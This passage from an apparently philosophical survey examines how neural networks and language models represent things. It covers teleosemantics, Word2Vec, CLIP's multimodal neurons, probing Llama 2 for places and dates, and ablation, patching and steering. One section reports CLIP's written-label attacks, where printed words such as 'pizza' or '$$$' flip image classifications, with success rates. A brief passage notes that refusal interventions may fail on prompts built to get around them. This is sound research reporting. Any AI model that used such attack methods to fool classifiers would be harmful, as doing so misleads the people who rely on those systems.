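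### Predicting text and tracking the world

Pretraining, the first stage of training, rewards a language model for predicting the next token. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) applies an account by Nicholas Shea, in which an outcome can count as success because of natural selection, learning from feedback, or its contribution to the system's own survival. On this account, pretraining gives the model the function of predicting text, and later fine-tuning may add tasks that require it to get facts right.

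Many people have written, falsely, that a goldfish's memory lasts three seconds. A model reduces its loss by predicting the word "seconds" in such a sentence, regardless of how long goldfish actually remember things. Millikan would look for the condition that explains the model's success, which in this case is a fact about how people continue that sentence.

But the function of the whole does not settle the function of its parts. A heart helps to deliver oxygen, and it does so by pumping. In the same way, a model that predicts records of chess games might do better if some of its states kept track of where the pieces are. Training would then preserve those states for tracking the pieces, as a means of predicting text. (Whether text can connect a state to real chess pieces at all is a further question.)

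Fine-tuning changes what counts as success. In a common method, people compare the model's answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and training then favours answers that the reward model scores highly. This rewards truth only to the extent that those people could recognise it. If a program checks the model's sums instead, success depends on whether the sums are right. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) also adapts teleosemantics to AI systems, and uses it to explain how a state of such a system could predicate a property of a thing, as "Bess is grey" applies greyness to Bess.

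Mallory, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, works through a much simpler language model with a theory like Millikan's. An embedding is the list of numbers that a model uses for a word. Umeå University's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, an abstract of a talk by Mallory, identifies the algorithm as Word2Vec, which Tomáš Mikolov introduced in 2013. In one version of Word2Vec, the model sees a word $w$ and has to predict each word $c$ that appears near it:

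$$P(c\mid w) = \frac{e^{\,u_c\cdot v_w}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\,u_{c'}\cdot v_w}}$$

The embedding of $w$ is $v_w$, and $u_c$ is a second list of numbers for $c$. Training adjusts both until words that often occur together have a large product $u_c \cdot v_w$. The consumer is plausibly the part of the model that turns $v_w$ into predictions. It succeeds with the embedding of "horse" if "saddle" and "stable" tend to appear near "horse".

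Mallory concludes that the descriptive content of an embedding is a fact about the contexts in which a word appears. The embedding of "horse" would then be about the word rather than about horses. Mallory also treats an embedding as a "pushmi-pullyu" representation, Millikan's term for one that both describes and directs, as a beaver's splash signals danger and prompts a dive. The embedding's directive part would presumably be to give certain words a high probability. This classification may not distinguish embeddings from other representations, since Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that the usual assumptions of teleosemantics would make every representation pushmi-pullyu.

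Embeddings also meet Millikan's condition that changes in a representation should correspond to changes in what it represents, as with the bees. For example, the step from "man" to "woman" is close to the step from "king" to "queen". On Mallory's account, this would show that the contexts of "man" and "woman" differ in a similar way to those of "king" and "queen", though people often take it to show that the model represents gender.

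Mallory distinguishes the content of a whole embedding from the contents of its features, so a direction within the embedding could still represent something else. The talk abstract also raises the question of whether designers' intentions help determine an artefact's function. If they do, and the designers wanted embeddings to capture what words mean, the embeddings' contents might be different.

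### Heemskerk's functions without a history

Heemskerk (2024), in *How Informational Teleosemantics Works*, uses functions but does not define them by their history. He adopts Robert Cummins's account, in which a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the system that we want to explain. Swampman's heart contributes to his circulation just as Davidson's does, so Swampman is no problem for this view.

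Heemskerk calls his theory maxMI, for "maximal mutual information". A state represents whichever item, from a set of candidates, it shares the most mutual information with. The function of the system that contains the state determines the candidates. Heemskerk illustrates this with an imaginary neuron that helps people recognise faces. The candidates are the distance between the eyes, the distance between the ears, and the width of the mouth. With the probabilities he invents, the neuron carries information about all three but most about the distance between the eyes, so according to maxMI it represents that distance.

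The horse unit shares more mutual information with "horse or cow at night" than with "horse", so if we used mutual information alone, we would choose the disjunction. If we are explaining how the network sorts photographs by species, the candidates are presumably species, and we would choose "horse". If the same network is part of an alarm that warns drivers of large animals on a road at night, there are other candidates and the answer may change. So the unit's function excludes the disjunction, and that function depends on which capacity we have chosen to explain.

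Defenders of selected functions also object that functions like Cummins's cannot account for malfunction. If a part's function is only what it contributes, a part that contributes nothing has no function to fail at. Heemskerk argues that such functions do allow for dysfunction. He notes that cognitive scientists regularly study patients with impairments to learn how normal systems work, so a theory of their practice has to account for the difference between normal and impaired systems.

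### Content that depends on future correction

Buckner bases a state's content on future learning instead of the state's history. When his three-year-old daughter first saw a tiger, she called it a big kitty. She had never been able to tell cats from tigers, so nothing in her learning history fixes "cat" as the content instead of "cat or tiger". Buckner thinks her state already meant "cat" because she would almost certainly learn to tell them apart once she found out about her mistake. On his theory, if error-correcting learning revised a state, it would probably make the state better at indicating some property in its environment, and that property is what the state represents.

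Buckner argues that this is not circular, because a learner can recognise an error without knowing what the state represents. It only has to compare its predictions with what it senses next. Someone who takes a plastic decoy for a duck expects it to quack. When it doesn't, she gives more weight to quacking and less to shape. She does not need to know where these revisions will end, and they don't require the future to affect the present.

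An experiment published in 2016 by Thomas Bugnyar, Stephan Reber and Buckner shows how such a theory could help settle a dispute about ravens, which guard their hidden food differently when another raven is watching. Sceptics had suggested that ravens respond only to the direction of the other bird's gaze and do not represent seeing. The researchers first taught ravens to spy through a peephole on an experimenter hiding food. Later the ravens hid their own food next to an open peephole while a loudspeaker played the sounds of another raven from behind it. They behaved as they did when a visible raven was watching, though there was no gaze to respond to. Buckner's theory predicts that they would extend what they knew about seeing to a new cue in this way if their state represents seeing.

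A frog never learns to ignore pellets, so its state has no content of this kind, though Buckner allows that it may have a simpler kind. The same seems to hold for a network whose weights no longer change, since it will keep misclassifying the same cows as horses. We could instead base a state's content on what would happen if training resumed, but that depends on the data. More photographs from farms might stop the horse unit from responding to cows, whereas training for the night-time road alarm might strengthen its response to them. Two identical networks would then have states with different contents because their developers were going to train them on different data, which is as odd as anything in the Swampman case.

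Buckner also excludes learning from labels, because whoever supplies the labels has already decided what counts as right. This rules out most image classifiers. Language models in pretraining fit better, because they learn by comparing their predictions with the text that follows. But if a state in such a model is wrong about horses, further pretraining can correct it only when the mistake makes the model predict text badly.

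## Near and far causes: pixels, words or things

A horse can affect the hypothetical horse unit only through a chain of other causes. Light travels from the horse to a camera, the camera records pixels, and earlier layers turn the pixels into activations. The unit's firing carries information about every link in this chain. A causal theory therefore has to explain why the unit represents the horse (a far, or distal, cause) rather than the pixels (near, or proximal, causes).

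The same problem arises for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that when someone hears a dog, her thought of a dog is caused by the dog, but also by the barking, the vibration of her eardrum and the movement of a small bone in her ear. Appealing to ideal conditions does not exclude these other causes, because even then a dog affects her thoughts only through her senses.

### More information about pixels than about horses

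Informational theories have particular trouble here, because a state can never carry more information about a far cause than about the near cause through which it acts. Let $S$ be the scene, $X$ the pixels and $R$ the unit's response. If the scene affects the response only through the pixels, then:

$$I(S;R) \le I(X;R)$$

In the set of 1,000 images used earlier, the unit's firing provides 0.34 bits of information about whether there is a horse and 0.53 bits about the pixels. The same pixels always produce the same response, so the 0.53 bits is all the uncertainty there was about whether the unit would fire. If a state represents whatever it shares the most mutual information with, then the unit represents the pixels rather than the horse, unless there are other grounds for excluding them.

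### Dretske's argument from constancy

In his 1981 book, Dretske answered that perception often stays constant while the near stimulus varies. Suppose a mare 1.5 metres tall stands 5 metres from an observer and then moves to 10 metres away. The angle she takes up in the observer's view halves, from about 0.30 to 0.15 radians, but she doesn't look half as tall. The visual system also uses cues to distance, and for small angles:

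$$\text{height} \approx \text{angle} \times \text{distance} = 0.30 \times 5 = 0.15 \times 10 = 1.5$$

If the same inner state occurs both times, it carries information about the mare's height but not about the size of her image on the retina. Dretske concluded that the state represents the height.

The horse unit also shows some constancy. It fires on 119 different images. When it fires, there is an 80% chance that the image shows a horse, but less than a 1% chance that it is any particular one of the 119.

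The objection is that the unit may instead represent a disjunction of near stimuli, "image 1 or image 2 or ... image 119". Of the two, only this disjunction meets Dretske's demand for certainty. The observer's state could similarly represent "a large image with cues that it is near, or a smaller image with cues that it is further away".

Dretske replied to this objection in 1986 that animals can learn new ways to recognise the same thing. An animal that recognises a poisonous plant by its smell may later learn to recognise it by its leaves, and then by the insects that live on it. Because the list of near stimuli that can produce the state has no fixed end, the plant is the only thing the state indicates throughout the animal's life.

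A critic can answer that the list is complete at any given moment, and that the content changes a little each time the animal learns. It would be strange if an animal's thought about a plant never had quite the same content twice, but the theory doesn't rule this out. The original reply is also weaker for a network whose weights no longer change, because its list of near stimuli is fixed. A defender of a theory based on function could still say that training kept the unit's response to certain pixels only as a means of responding to horses.

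### One person in photographs, drawings and print

The constancy argument is stronger when the near stimuli have little in common. In 2005, neuroscientists reported a neuron in a human brain that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to drawings of her and to her written name. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found similar neurons in CLIP, an OpenAI system whose image network and text network are trained together to match images with their captions. One neuron in the image network responds to photographs of Spider-Man, to comic-book drawings of him and to an image of the word "spider". In an older image network, a neuron that detected people's faces in photographs did not respond significantly to drawings or text.

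Another CLIP neuron responds to Donald Trump. The researchers labelled about 650 images by hand, without knowing how strongly each activated the neuron. Over 90% of the images with activations more than 30 standard deviations from zero were related to Trump. A photograph of his face and a picture of his printed name share hardly any visual pattern, so the obvious explanation for the neuron's response to both is that both relate to him.

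But they are also connected by their captions, which tend to mention him. CLIP's training rewards its image network for predicting which caption goes with an image. The neuron also responds, more weakly, to his associates Mike Pence and Steve Bannon. Goh and colleagues compare such neurons to a landscape of associations in which the person is the tallest peak. They generally think of these neurons as a visual version of features for topics, in which case a weak response to Pence is not a mistake.

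### Written-label attacks

If a neuron responds to a thing and to its name, someone can fool the network by writing the name on a picture of something else. Goh and colleagues showed CLIP a picture of a chihuahua, and it gave that breed the highest probability, 17.5%. When they printed the word "pizza" in eight places on the picture, the probability of pizza rose to 83.7% and that of chihuahua fell to 1.5%.

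They then measured how often this works on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with a thousand classes. An attack succeeded if it changed the most probable class to the target. For the four attacks below, they trained a linear classifier on CLIP's activations:

| Text added | Target class | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | Waste container | 7.6% | 95.4% |
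| shark | Great white shark | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| \$\$\$ | Piggy bank | 7.0% | 36.4% |

The researchers' most successful attack worked 97% of the time. They had searched for words that would work, so this figure is not an estimate for words in general.

OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* traces the last attack to a neuron for finance, which responds to both piggy banks and a string of dollar signs. If that neuron represents the presence of a piggy bank, the dollar signs make it misrepresent the picture. If it represents the topic of money, its response is correct, and the mistake occurs later, when the classifier treats the topic as evidence of a piggy bank.

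The classifier also had no suitable answer, since ImageNet has no class for a dog with dollar signs printed on it. In another version of the attack, CLIP chose between captions, and rewording them made the attack much less effective. This suggests that the image network can distinguish a thing from its name to some extent, even if a single neuron responds to both.

The attacks also complicate the idea of a far cause. When a camera photographs the word "shark" on a piece of paper, the paper is the object in front of it, so by Grice's analysis a perceiver would see the paper. But sharks are also among the picture's causes, because people who had encountered sharks gave the word its use. A network that receives only text is connected to sharks only in this indirect way.

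### The octopus and the telegraph cable

Mount Etna can affect a language model only through what people wrote after seeing the mountain or hearing about it. The near causes of the model's activations are tokens. Does the model's word "Etna" refer to the mountain?

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known argument for doubt in 2020. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which, though it has never seen the things they refer to. It then cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of the islanders. The octopus manages small talk, but when the other islander writes that a bear is attacking her and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, it cannot help because it doesn't know what "bear" or "stick"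 stands for. Bender and Koller concluded that a system cannot learn meaning from the form of language alone.

The story has turned out to be a poor prediction of behaviour. Current language models can give sensible advice about bears, having trained on vastly more text than two islanders could exchange. But good advice does not show what connects the word "bear" to bears, and Bender and Koller's argument was mainly about that connection.

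### Inherited reference

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that a word can refer to something even if whoever produces the word knows almost nothing about that thing. They imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to form the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and the tracks mean nothing. They contrast this with Luke, a logic student who sends the same sentence as a text message. He has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which wrongly credited Peano with this proof. Luke has still said something false about Peano, even though his only substantial belief about Peano is actually true of Kurt Gödel.

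On their account, Luke's word refers to Peano because Luke got it from a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. They draw on externalism about reference, which Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed. In one of Putnam's examples, a speaker who cannot tell elms from beeches points at an elm and says "This is a beech". She is wrong, so her word "beech" must refer to beeches, even though nothing in her mind distinguishes them from elms. Her word can refer to beeches partly because ordinary speakers defer to experts about such words.

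Language models train on text with the same kind of history. Mandelkern and Linzen therefore think the important question is whether a model belongs to the linguistic community. They think its ordinary-looking use of language counts in favour of membership, but they don't claim to have settled the question. If they are right, the octopus's word "bear" could refer to bears even though the octopus would not recognise one. Bender and Koller could still be right that the octopus has not learned the connection between the word and bears.

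One objection is that referring requires an intention. *Making AI Intelligible* explains that, for Kripke, someone who picks up a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person she heard it from. It is doubtful that a model trained only to predict text intends anything. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who also defend the view that AI systems' words can refer, think the standard externalist theories are modelled too closely on human speakers and need adapting. This seems right if reference depends on intentions. Training does make a model continue the community's use of a name, but that is at most a substitute for the intention Kripke required.

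If history fixes reference, though, we can't tell what a network's words refer to by examining the network alone. Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that its lakes and rivers contain a different liquid, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Before anyone knew the chemistry, people there would have written the same texts as people here. A language model trained on those texts could have exactly the same weights as one trained on ours, but its word "water" would refer to XYZ.

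### Grounding internal states

Mandelkern and Linzen write about a model's words and leave open whether the model itself refers to anything. The word "Etna" might refer to Etna even if no activation in the network represents where Etna is.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière distinguish several meanings of "grounding", such as a connection to the senses and to movement, and argue that the one that matters for internal states is referential grounding, the connection between a state and what it is about. They hold that this requires a suitable causal relation to the thing and a function that involves it, which a model could get from fine-tuning or, in limited domains, from pretraining alone.

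Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a language model doesn't need a body or a camera for its states to refer, and that having one wouldn't be enough. An example from Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, supports the second point. A rock hangs from a tree in the garden of an Australian club, and a sign explains that if the rock is wet, it is raining. The other rocks in the garden are also in direct contact with the weather and carry information about it, but they were not made to represent it.

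The internal states a network learns from text can later respond to images. Schwettmann (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text Only Transformers*, studied a language model that was trained only on text and then connected to an image network through a single trained linear layer. Some neurons in the language model turned the image input into matching words, and changing those neurons affected the captions it wrote. This shows that the language model's existing states needed little change to respond to images. It doesn't show that the neurons were about visible things beforehand, because the linear layer learned from captioned images.

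### Finding places and dates in Llama 2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a map inside Llama 2, a family of language models trained on text. They gave the models names such as "Caspian Sea" and "Cleopatra", recorded the activation vector at the last token of each name, and trained linear probes to predict a location or date. For the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, the probes reached these scores on names they had not seen:

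| Names | Property | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 39,585 places around the world | Latitude and longitude | 0.911 |
| 29,997 places in the United States | Latitude and longitude | 0.864 |
| 19,838 places in New York City | Latitude and longitude | 0.359 |
| 37,539 historical figures | Year of death | 0.835 |
| 31,321 songs, films and books | Release date | 0.885 |
| 28,389 newspaper headlines | Publication date | 0.746 |

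These results show some constancy, because very different names share a direction that goes with the latitude of the places they refer to. A probe trained without any examples of one type of place, such as natural landmarks, still located places of that type fairly well. Its error for a place is the share of other places that it put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself. Leaving out those examples raised the error from 0.113 to 0.147, where guessing would give 0.5.

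But the map might have come from the probe rather than the model. Suppose the model has a separate feature for each country. A probe could learn from its training labels to add 42 degrees of latitude for Italy and 62 for Norway, and would do well even if nothing in the model put Norway north of Italy. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving whole countries out of the probes' training data, and the average error rose from 0.071 to 0.164. The probes usually put a missing country in the right direction from the others but not in the right place, which they treated as weak evidence that the model itself represents some geography.

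They also found individual neurons that respond to location or date. One passage they tested describes Mount Etna as one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe. When they set one location neuron to zero, the model's probability for the word "Europe" fell to about a seventh of its original value. This is one of the ten passages where the change worsened the model's prediction most, so it doesn't show how much the neuron usually matters.

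On Mandelkern and Linzen's theory of reference, the probe results are irrelevant, because "Borden Avenue Bridge" can refer to a bridge in New York even if the model has no information about its location, just as "Peano" refers to Peano in Luke's message. Coelho Mollo and Millière could count the probes as evidence that activations carry information about location, but would also need evidence that training kept those activations because they carry it. A sceptic like Bender or Koller could say that the probes recover a pattern in the text, and that the researchers connected this pattern to the earth when they supplied the coordinates.

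Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, give a reason to be cautious about any probe. If someone throws block letters into a pond, a good enough instrument might recover the word they spell from the ripples, even though the pond wouldn't represent the word.

### How much comes from the company words keep

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested how much of the map is available without a language model. He used word vectors, such as Word2Vec's embeddings and a similar set called GloVe, and averaged those of the words in each name. He also used vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, each of which belongs to one particular place or person. He then trained the same kind of probe on Gurnee and Tegmark's data. On the names for which all the vectors were available, the results were:

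| Source of the vectors | $R^2$, latitude / longitude | Median error for places | $R^2$, year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

Ordinary associations between words can carry this information. Barenholtz found that the names of eastern places have vectors closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while those of western places are closer to the names of American universities.

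He also found that a high score doesn't require a detailed map. Guessing the average position of each place's country gives an $R^2$ of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Llama 2's probe did worse than that, and put places within a country in only roughly the right order, with a correlation of 0.35 for latitude. When he left out whole continents, every probe did worse than guessing the average position of the missing places.

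This weakens the case for a map considerably but does not remove it. The article vectors had an advantage, since someone had already worked out which place each name referred to, whereas Llama 2 had only the name. When Barenholtz removed everything that a linear probe could use to identify the country, a new probe on what remained ordered places within countries better than before, with a correlation of 0.55 for latitude. Also removing the structure shared with word vectors lowered the correlation only to 0.46. So Llama 2 seems to contain some finer geographic detail that these word vectors lack. Gurnee and Tegmark's results for the United States, which Barenholtz did not reanalyse, also suggest this, though information about which state each place is in would account for some of them.

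In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of order without training a probe. They took the vectors that commercial models produce for whole texts, subtracted those of a few late examples from those of a few early ones, and ranked the remaining texts along the resulting direction. This recovered a meaningful chronological order, including for presidents' State of the Union speeches from 1988 to 2019. A probe's training cannot have supplied that order, but speeches from the same years share names and topics, so word associations could explain it.

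*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) fits a curve instead of a straight line to Llama 2's activations for songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. The curve describes the vehicle better, but activations that tracked changes in vocabulary from decade to decade, rather than release dates, could also form a curve.

Barenholtz contrasts representing a property of the world with carrying information already available from word associations. The contrast is less sharp for a causal theory, because the words people use with "Sicily" depend partly on where Sicily is. These associations may therefore be how the island's location affects the model. In that case they are an intermediate cause, like the pixels between a horse and the horse unit, and finding them doesn't show that the model represents only the associations.

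It doesn't show that the content goes any further, either. Gurnee and Tegmark cite a 2012 study by Max Louwerse and Nick Benesh, who found that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the spatial layout of Middle-earth. Middle-earth doesn't exist, so it can't have caused the text. A causal theorist can say that the far cause was J. R. R. Tolkien's conception of Middle-earth. But people's conceptions of Sicily also come between the island and everything written about it, so the theorist still has to explain why a state in Llama 2 would represent where Sicily is rather than where people think it is.

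## Use: what a feature does inside the network

Gurnee and Tegmark's probes could predict a place's latitude from Llama 2's activations, but they would have worked equally well if no later layer used latitude. Brains also contain unused information. In a study of human vision cited by Hu and colleagues, researchers could tell what category of thing a person was looking at from activity in much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicted how the person would categorise it. A common requirement for representation is that the system use the information its states carry, and *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) turns this requirement into testable conditions.

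### Information that a network does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, made a property useless for a task and then looked for it in networks that had learned the task. The task was to classify whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. From 392,702 training pairs, the researchers selected the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense could not help a network learn the task from these pairs, because it never varied. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of network on equally large random samples from the full set of pairs.

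They then trained probes to tell from a network's activations whether a new sentence was in the past or the present tense. They did the same for singular and plural subjects and objects. These are the probes' accuracies for a network that reads each sentence word by word in both directions:

| Property | Word embeddings at the start | Property varied in training | Property never varied |
|---|---|---|---|
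| Tense | Pretrained | 80.4% | 78.4% |
| Tense | Random | 63.9% | 62.9% |
| Number of the subject | Pretrained | 81.5% | 78.9% |
| Number of the subject | Random | 69.1% | 68.8% |
| Number of the object | Pretrained | 72.7% | 72.8% |
| Number of the object | Random | 63.9% | 62.0% |

Guessing would be right half the time. The probes did almost as well when the network had no use for the property as when it might have had one. Much of the information came from embeddings pretrained on a large body of text, since accuracy fell sharply when the network started with random ones. Even then, accuracy stayed above chance, and whether the property had varied still made little difference.

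The rules used to select sentences by tense agreed with the original labels of the probing data only 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences may have been included by mistake. Ravichander and colleagues also ran an experiment without this problem, in which a network had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, *a* or *b*. They inserted a *c* at a random later position in half of the strings. The *c* was irrelevant to the answer, yet a probe could detect it well above chance. Smaller networks retained less information about it. Training does not directly penalise a network for keeping useless information, so such information may survive because the network has room for it.

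Ravichander and colleagues think a probe's failure can be more informative than its success, presumably because a network cannot use information that its activations do not contain. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, is more cautious. A probe may fail just because it is too simple, so Yetman gives weight to failure only if every probe researchers try fails.

A successful probe may also have detected something other than the intended property. Yetman describes an experiment in which Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to separate true statements from false ones using a LLaMA model's activations. The probes did well on the original kinds of statement, but their accuracy fell sharply on negated versions, in some cases to below chance. They had probably picked up something that was merely correlated with truth in the original statements.

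### Ablation, patching and steering

To see what interventions add, suppose that the network turns the horse unit's activation $a$ into a probability that the photograph shows a horse:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-5)}}$$

For the photograph of Bess, $a$ is 8.3 and $p$ is 0.96. For a photograph of an empty field, $a$ is 0.2 and $p$ is 0.01.

If the researcher ablates the unit (sets it to zero) on Bess's photograph and runs the later layers as usual, the probability of a horse falls to 0.01, so the answer for this photograph depends on the unit. But ablation removes all the information the unit carried, so the result does not show which piece mattered.

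A more selective ablation removes only the part of the activation vector that lies along one direction, such as the direction a probe has found:

$$h' = h - (d\cdot h)\,d$$

In the earlier example, with $h = (2, 0, 1)$ and $d = (0.6, 0, 0.8)$, the new vector is $(0.8, 0, -0.6)$. Its product with $d$ is zero, so a probe that reads only this direction no longer gets any information from it. Yanai Elazar and colleagues also used a linear projection to remove information. Harding explains that they compared the effect with that of projecting the activations into a random space of the same size, because removing any part of a vector may do some damage. According to Hu and colleagues, Elazar's group found that a probe's accuracy does not necessarily match how much the network's behaviour depends on the property.

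In activation patching, the researcher saves the unit's activation of 8.3 from the run on Bess's photograph, substitutes it for the 0.2 in a run on the empty field, and then runs the later layers. The probability of a horse rises to 0.96. Ablation showed that the network needed the unit's activation to recognise Bess, and patching shows that this activation is enough to make it identify a horse in the empty field. Patching also uses a value that the unit actually takes, though that value may not normally occur alongside the other activations from a field. Hu and colleagues warn that the result can depend on how the researcher alters the input and measures the effect.

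For steering, the researcher adds a multiple of a direction to the activation vector:

$$h' = h + c\,d$$

If $c$ is 3, the vector in the example becomes $(3.8, 0, 3.4)$, and its extent along $d$ rises from 2 to 5. Researchers often steer much harder than this. Ronge and colleagues describe an Anthropic experiment with an SAE latent for transit infrastructure in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 language model. The model normally answered "Walk" when asked for the best way to get to a grocery store down the street. When the researchers clamped the latent at five times its maximum activation, the model recommended walking across the bridge.

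This shows that later layers can turn the latent's direction into text about bridges. It is weaker evidence about what the latent does in ordinary use, because the latent never reaches such a value there. Joshi and colleagues also cite research in which a probe read a property accurately, but steering along the probe's direction did not reliably change the network's behaviour.

Joshi and colleagues use a model that refuses harmful requests to illustrate what each kind of evidence supports. If a probe can predict refusal from a layer's activations, those activations contain information about refusal. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they affect refusal on the prompts tested. This does not show that the researcher has found the mechanism of refusal, or that her change would work on new prompts designed to get around it.

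### Freiesleben's two conditions

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, requires evidence of both causes and effects. On his definition, a part $U$ of a network represents a concept $C$ if:

1. $U$ activates when the network receives instances of $C$, and
2. removing or changing $U$ removes or changes the functional role of $C$ in the network's predictions.

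For example, a part of the network represents addition if it activates whenever the network adds and the network can't solve ordinary addition problems without it. Ronge and colleagues quote almost the same definition from a 2026 version of Freiesleben's work and adopt it as a working hypothesis for SAE latents.

Freiesleben applies these conditions to a well-known method for labelling units in image classifiers. David Bau and colleagues compared the region of an image where a unit was active with the region people had marked as showing a concept. They counted a unit as a detector if the overlap was at least 4%, and their best examples reached only about 30%. In one network, up to 37 units counted as detectors of aeroplanes. In follow-up work, removing units lowered accuracy on the relevant class by only about 8% on average, though in one case by 50%. Freiesleben infers that removing all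 37 aeroplane units would probably do little harm, and takes this as evidence that they do not represent aeroplanes.

The low overlaps support his scepticism, but this inference seems too quick. If 37 units respond to aeroplanes, the other 36 may compensate when one is removed. We would then expect removing a single unit to have little effect, even if the network relied heavily on all 37 together.

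Freiesleben is interested in how scientific models represent things, as the variable $m$ represents mass in Newton's laws. He does not require that the part of the network representing a concept could also misrepresent it.

### Harding's three conditions

Harding does include a condition about error. On her account, a network's activations represent a property if:

1. the activations carry information about the property,
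2. the network uses this information to perform its task, and
3. it is possible, at least in principle, for the activations to misrepresent the property.

To make these conditions testable, let $h(s)$ be a layer's activation vector for input $s$, and let $g_Z$ be a probe that turns this vector into a probability for each label of a property $Z$. The information condition holds if some probe has a low enough average loss on inputs it was not trained on.

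The use condition is harder to test, because nobody knows in advance how the later layers read the information. Harding uses probes as stand-ins for them, and suggests choosing small, linear ones. An intervention $a$ counts as an ablation in her sense only if it makes every such successful probe less certain about $Z$:

$$H\big(g_Z(a(h(s)))\big) > H\big(g_Z(h(s))\big)$$

It must also leave the network's information about every other property $Y$ nearly unchanged:

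$$D_{KL}\big(g_Y(h(s)) \,\big\|\, g_Y(a(h(s)))\big) \approx 0$$

Here $H$ is uncertainty, and $D_{KL}$ measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If a probe gives a horse a probability of 0.98 before the ablation and 0.5 afterwards, its uncertainty rises from 0.14 bits to 1 bit. In practice a researcher cannot try every probe or every other property, so she uses a reasonable selection.

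The network uses a piece of information if ablating it makes the output worse in the expected way. Suppose a language model is continuing "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If a researcher removes the information about whether the subject is singular, the two words should become about equally likely. If the model switches to "was" instead, the researcher has probably damaged its information about tense.

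Harding tests for misrepresentation by correcting the activations. If $p_Z(s)$ gives the true probabilities of the labels, a correction has to bring the probes closer to them, again without disturbing other properties:

$$D_{KL}\big(p_Z(s) \,\big\|\, g_Z(a(h(s)))\big) < D_{KL}\big(p_Z(s) \,\big\|\, g_Z(h(s))\big)$$

Suppose a probe gives "no horse" a probability of only 0.1 for a photograph of a cow at night. The distance from the truth is 3.3 bits. An intervention that raises the probability to 0.8 reduces the distance to 0.3 bits. If the intervention also changes the network's answer from "horse" to "cow", the original activations misrepresented the photograph.

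Harding's example is a language model that classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One possible explanation is that the model treats "waltzes" as a verb. A researcher can test this by changing the activations until the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun. If the explanation is right, the model should then rate the sentence as more likely to be grammatical.

The test assumes that the researcher has chosen a property. If she chooses "horse or cow at night", the original activations for the cow were correct. Both properties may meet the information and use conditions, and both can be misrepresented, since the unit also fires for a few other images. The control condition is little help in choosing between them, because they differ on only 20 of the 1,000 images. Harding allows that when a researcher cannot change the information about one property without changing the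 information about another, it may be indeterminate which one the activations represent.

She also stipulates the task, so whether an output is better or worse depends on that choice. Her conditions therefore do not solve the disjunction problem. She presents them as building blocks for different theories of content, including Neander's and Millikan's.

### Whether a representation must be able to be wrong

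Yetman proposes conditions that are together enough for representation, and leaves out misrepresentation. An internal state represents something if:

1. it carries information about that thing,
2. the system can exploit the information,
3. exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to that thing, and
4. the state plays a part in the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

Behaviour is "robust" if small changes in the circumstances would not disrupt it. Yetman ties representation to robust behaviour in general, whereas Harding ties it to one task. A map of Toronto helps explain how its owner gets between any two places in the city, so it would be odd to say she has a different representation for each journey.

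Yetman drops the requirement that a representation be able to misrepresent, mainly because accuracy does not by itself explain success. Someone with a perfect map will reliably get lost if they line up its compass the wrong way round. A map that shows only the motorways correctly will still serve a driver who stays on them. Yetman adds that knowledge is a kind of representation, even though nobody can know something false.

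These examples show that an accurate representation can lead to failure and an inaccurate one to success. Harding can accept both, since she holds only that errors typically make performance worse. She also requires only that misrepresentation be possible, and both maps could be wrong about a street. The point about knowledge is not decisive either. Someone who knows that it is raining is in a state that could presumably have occurred on a dry day, when it would have been a false belief.

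Without a condition about error, Yetman's conditions also do less to stop a state from representing whatever causes it, which would bring back the disjunction problem. Leaving it out is not a mistake, because Yetman does not try to explain what determines content, but any theory meant to allow for error needs such a condition.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so the legal moves depend on who owns every disc. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on millions of game records that listed moves, such as A4 and E6, but did not include the board or the rules. Yetman reports that the network, Othello-GPT, learned to predict legal moves up to 99.99% of the time.

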